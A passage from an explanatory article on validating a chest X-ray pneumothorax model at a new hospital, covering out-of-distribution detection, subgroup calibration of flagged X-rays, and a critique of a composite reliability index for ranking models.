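| Brier score of a constant prediction | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.073 | −0.015 |
| Share flagged | 5% (4 to 6) | 15% (14 to 16) | | |

The hospital also tests the detector on three types of OOD image, with 200 patients for each.

| OOD images | Detection AUROC | FPR95 (share of OOD images accepted) |
|---|---|---|
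| Other parts of the body | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.00) | 1% (0 to 4) |
| Chest X-rays too dark to read | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 12% (8 to 17) |
| Children's chest X-rays | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) | 38% (32 to 45) |

### Reading the verdict

Someone who saw only the overall results for the new hospital would probably recalibrate the model. It predicts about 541 cases of pneumothorax, but only 390 patients have it, and the calibration slope of 0.70 means its predictions are too extreme.

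Recalibrating on all 4,000 patients would be a mistake, because nearly all of the error comes from the flagged ones. The fitted formula would lower every 80% prediction to 52%, even for accepted patients, whose probabilities are already right. Among accepted patients with a prediction of 80%, 78% are sick.

For the flagged patients, the model's net benefit at this threshold is below zero, so marking none of their X-rays as urgent would be better than using the model. It gives an 80% risk to 161 of the 564 healthy patients in this group, compared with 54 of the 3,046 healthy patients who weren't flagged. If most of the flagged X-rays come from a mobile bedside machine, where folds of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, the hospital should hide the model's probability on flagged X-rays and have radiologists decide how soon to read them. They can't leave these X-rays until last,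 because 36 of the patients have a pneumothorax.

None of the three OOD test sets included X-rays from the mobile machine. The rise in flags from 5% to 15% was the first sign of a problem, and the separate results for flagged and accepted patients showed that the flags were useful.

The model meets the requirements for accepted patients, and the share flagged is below 20%. But the detector fails on children, because it accepts 38% of their X-rays. The hospital could solve this without a better detector by checking each patient's age before the X-ray reaches the model. The hospital could then use the model for adults without recalibrating it, as long as radiologists handle the flagged X-rays.

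The flagged group has few sick patients, so some of its results are imprecise. Its true AUROC could be anywhere from near chance to a mediocre 0.73. The calibration error is so large that this imprecision doesn't affect the decision, but the hospital would need more flagged patients to test a repaired model on this group.

### Can one number replace the table?

Developers comparing many models may want a single score. Koyun proposes one in PRISM, the pathology benchmark, called the Composite Reliability Index:

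index = AUROC × (1 − ECE) × stability

The ECE is measured after temperature scaling. Stability is the AUROC on new data divided by the AUROC at the source, averaged over the tests and capped at 1. The index does not measure OOD detection.

The argument for multiplying the parts is that a model can't make up for a zero on one with high scores on the others. Koyun also tried other rules, including adding the parts and using only the worst one. The models' rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations between 0.71 and 1.00.

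The penalty is weaker than it sounds, because the parts are rarely close to zero. Even a model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration errors that matter to patients can also have little effect on the index. For two equally stable models, an AUROC of 0.90 with an ECE of 0.10 gives the same index as an AUROC of 0.81 with perfect calibration. If 10% of patients are sick, the first model could be predicting twice as many cases as occur.

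Another problem is that the stability term can cancel out the source AUROC. With one source and one new hospital, multiplying the source AUROC by the ratio of the two AUROCs gives the AUROC at the new hospital, unless the model does better there than at the source. The invented classifier has an ECE of 0 at the source, so its index is 0.85, the same as its AUROC at the new hospital. The index would still be 0.85 if the calibration errors affected every patient instead of mainly the flagged ones.

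A ratio can also favour models that discriminated poorly on the source data, because they had less performance to lose. CLIP, the network trained on everyday images, had the lowest source AUROC on five of the six collections, but it ranked fourth of eight on the index with all the training labels and second with 1% of them. UNI, a pathology network with a source AUROC of 0.954, ranked last with all the labels because its AUROC fell to 0.49 on the new data.

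Those tests changed the task as well as the images, and almost every network did little better than chance. When Koyun compared hospitals that used the same definition of tumour, the index ranked the specialised pathology networks above CLIP, and its ranking broadly matched those from each of its components. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which tests go into the stability term.

Koyun describes the index as a heuristic for screening models and reports its parts separately. Nobody has validated it against a clinical outcome, and Koyun states it does not measure readiness for clinical use. A developer with dozens of candidate networks could reasonably use it to decide which ones to test in full.
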